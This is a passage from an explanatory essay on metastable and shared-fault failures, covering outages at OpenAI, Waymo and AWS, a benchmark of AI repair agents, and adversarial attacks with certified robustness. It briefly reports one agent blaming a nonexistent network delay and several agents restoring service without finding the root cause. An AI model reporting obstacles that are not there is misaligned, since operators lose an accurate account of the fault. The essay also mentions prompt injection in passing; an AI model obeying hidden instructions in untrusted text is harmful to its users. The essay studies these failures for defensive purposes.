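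The trigger was present the whole time, and service began to recover as soon as engineers regained access. The outage was therefore an overload that also locked out the people trying to fix it. Some clusters may be an exception. They stayed degraded because many services were trying to download files at once, and engineers had to intervene again. OpenAI does not say whether the downloads would eventually have finished without help.

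### Waymo's stalled cars

A power cut on 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

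According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, the first traffic lights went out around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though not all were at dark traffic lights.

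Waymo had about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company did not pause the service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Its cars got in the way of emergency services at least three times, and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, says one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

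Waymo says that waiting cars added to congestion, and that congestion may have caused some of the stops. If cars stuck in traffic also asked for help, the backlog of requests would have grown through a feedback loop. But traffic lights were still out when Waymo suspended the service, so its figures cannot show whether the backlog would have outlasted the power cut. The simplest explanation is that requests came in faster than operators could answer them.

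Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send them less often. Both changes would help whether or not there was a loop.

### AI agents as repairers

AWS had no established procedure for recovering the program that managed its leases, so engineers tried several remedies before one worked. Companies now sell AI agents for this kind of repair. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 90 faults in running systems, some of them metastable failures.

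Each metastable problem combined two faults. One was an application setting that multiplied work, such as a 50-millisecond time limit with up to 30 retries. The other was a cap on processing power or memory, which produced no error messages but left the system little room to recover. Clark and colleagues call the application setting the trigger, although a retry rule is usually called part of the feedback loop.

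The agents reliably found the application setting but almost never found the cap. In the one run where Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found the cap, it dismissed the setting as a side effect. No agent identified how the two interacted.

Some agents restored service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the application. A restart clears the backlog, so it can end a metastable failure even when nobody has understood it. But the cap remains, and the system is less able to absorb the next disturbance. In another run, an agent blamed a nonexistent network delay and never restarted anything.

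Clark and colleagues group the metastable failures with other new kinds of fault, and the whole group has only 13 problems. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fully solved the problem in 28% of its runs on this group, compared with 61% on problems from older benchmarks. When the test added distracting minor faults, its score on the 13 problems rose to 49%, which is hard to explain except by chance. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models may do better.

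### Disturbances chosen by an attacker

The outages above were accidental. Kerner's breakdown probability also describes accidents, since it depends on how often ordinary traffic happens to produce a disturbance large enough to cause a breakdown. But an attacker searches for a disturbance that works, so a failure that would almost never happen by chance may be easy to cause on purpose.

The difference is easy to calculate for image classifiers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, which can be scaled to between 0 and 1. The size of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these values. If the boundary between two labels is flat and lies 0.5 away from an image, an attacker who knows the right direction needs a change only slightly larger than 0.5.

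Random noise is spread over all directions. If the noise on each of the 150,528 values has a standard deviation of 0.1, its total size is about 0.1 × √150,528 = 39, but its movement towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The noise crosses the boundary only if that movement exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million attempts. A test with random disturbances would therefore make this classifier look safe, because the noise is almost always harmless even though it is nearly 80 times larger than the attacker's change.

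A certified radius is a proven distance within which no change to a given input, in any direction, can alter the model's answer. In Kerner's terms, it is a lower limit on the critical disturbance, and any successful attack gives an upper limit.

One widely used way to obtain such a guarantee is randomized smoothing. The classifier labels many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and the most common label wins. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label receives a share p of the votes, above one half, the certified radius is

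R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, for example, R is about 0.5. The formula is exact for a flat boundary, and Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no other shape is worse. Since p comes from a finite number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

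Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. By 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71%. The guarantee is still narrow, because a change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image alters each pixel value by about a third of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

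Distance is an even poorer measure for language models. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, describes attacks in which instructions hidden in untrusted text override a model's normal behaviour. Their effect depends on what the text means, and a short passage can have more effect than a long one. A certified radius also does not measure how long a failure lasts. A classifier that mislabels one image can label the next one correctly, so it can have a critical disturbance without a metastable state.

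Servers can have similar guarantees. Huang and colleagues prove that a trigger cannot cause a metastable failure in their model if the load it adds and the capacity it removes total less than the spare capacity. For example, if a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700, a trigger that adds fewer than 300 and removes no capacity cannot cause such a failure. They also prove that if the normal load is low enough, no temporary trigger of any size can cause one. If retries can at most triple the load, and nothing else reduces capacity, the limit for this server is about 333 requests a second, a third of its capacity. Both results hold whether the trigger is an accident or an attack.

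The first guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of capacity. In Lu and colleagues' surge experiment, doubling the load trapped the server because the cache had too little spare capacity, even though the processor had plenty.

### Faults shared by many copies

A moving jam can carry a breakdown from one bottleneck to the next. Copies of an AI model or configuration can fail together even when nothing passes between them, because they share a fault. Kerner's formula for the risk to a road network multiplies the probabilities that each bottleneck stays free of breakdown, which assumes that breakdowns are independent. That assumption can be badly wrong for AI systems that share a fault.

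Take 20 servers that each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day.

| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one server fails | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 fail together | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1% |

A fault shared by all servers causes trouble less often than independent faults do, but it leaves no healthy server to take over. An operator who knew only how often individual servers fail could not tell the two situations apart.

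Sixteen days before its December outage, OpenAI had a smaller one that began similarly. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API*, the company sent one configuration change to all clusters. Small clusters handled it, but it overwhelmed the control servers in three of the largest. Cluster size acted as a threshold in both outages. But the clusters failed because each had received the same change, so isolating the first one would not have protected the others.

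Shared equipment has the same effect as shared software. OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* describes how a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre on 26 December 2024 made more than 90% of requests fail on several OpenAI products. Waymo's cars shared a rule and a pool of operators. Human drivers at a dark traffic light each decide for themselves, whereas hundreds of cars with the same software may all send requests for help to the same few people.

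A model update can also introduce a fault into every copy at once. Companies try to limit this risk with staged rollouts, in which a few copies receive a change first, but each stage must last long enough for a fault to appear. In December 2024, OpenAI applied its monitoring software to all clusters within 29 minutes. Services could still use stored addresses for up to 20 minutes after the control servers failed, so the damage was not visible until much of the rollout had gone ahead.

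A shared fault can also be the disturbance that starts a metastable failure. In the AWS outage, the checks that kept leases active all depended on the same database. The program would probably have re-established the leases if only a few had expired at a time, since it had handled routine work until then. Because the database failure affected all the leases at once, the program had more leases to re-establish than it could process before its attempts timed out.
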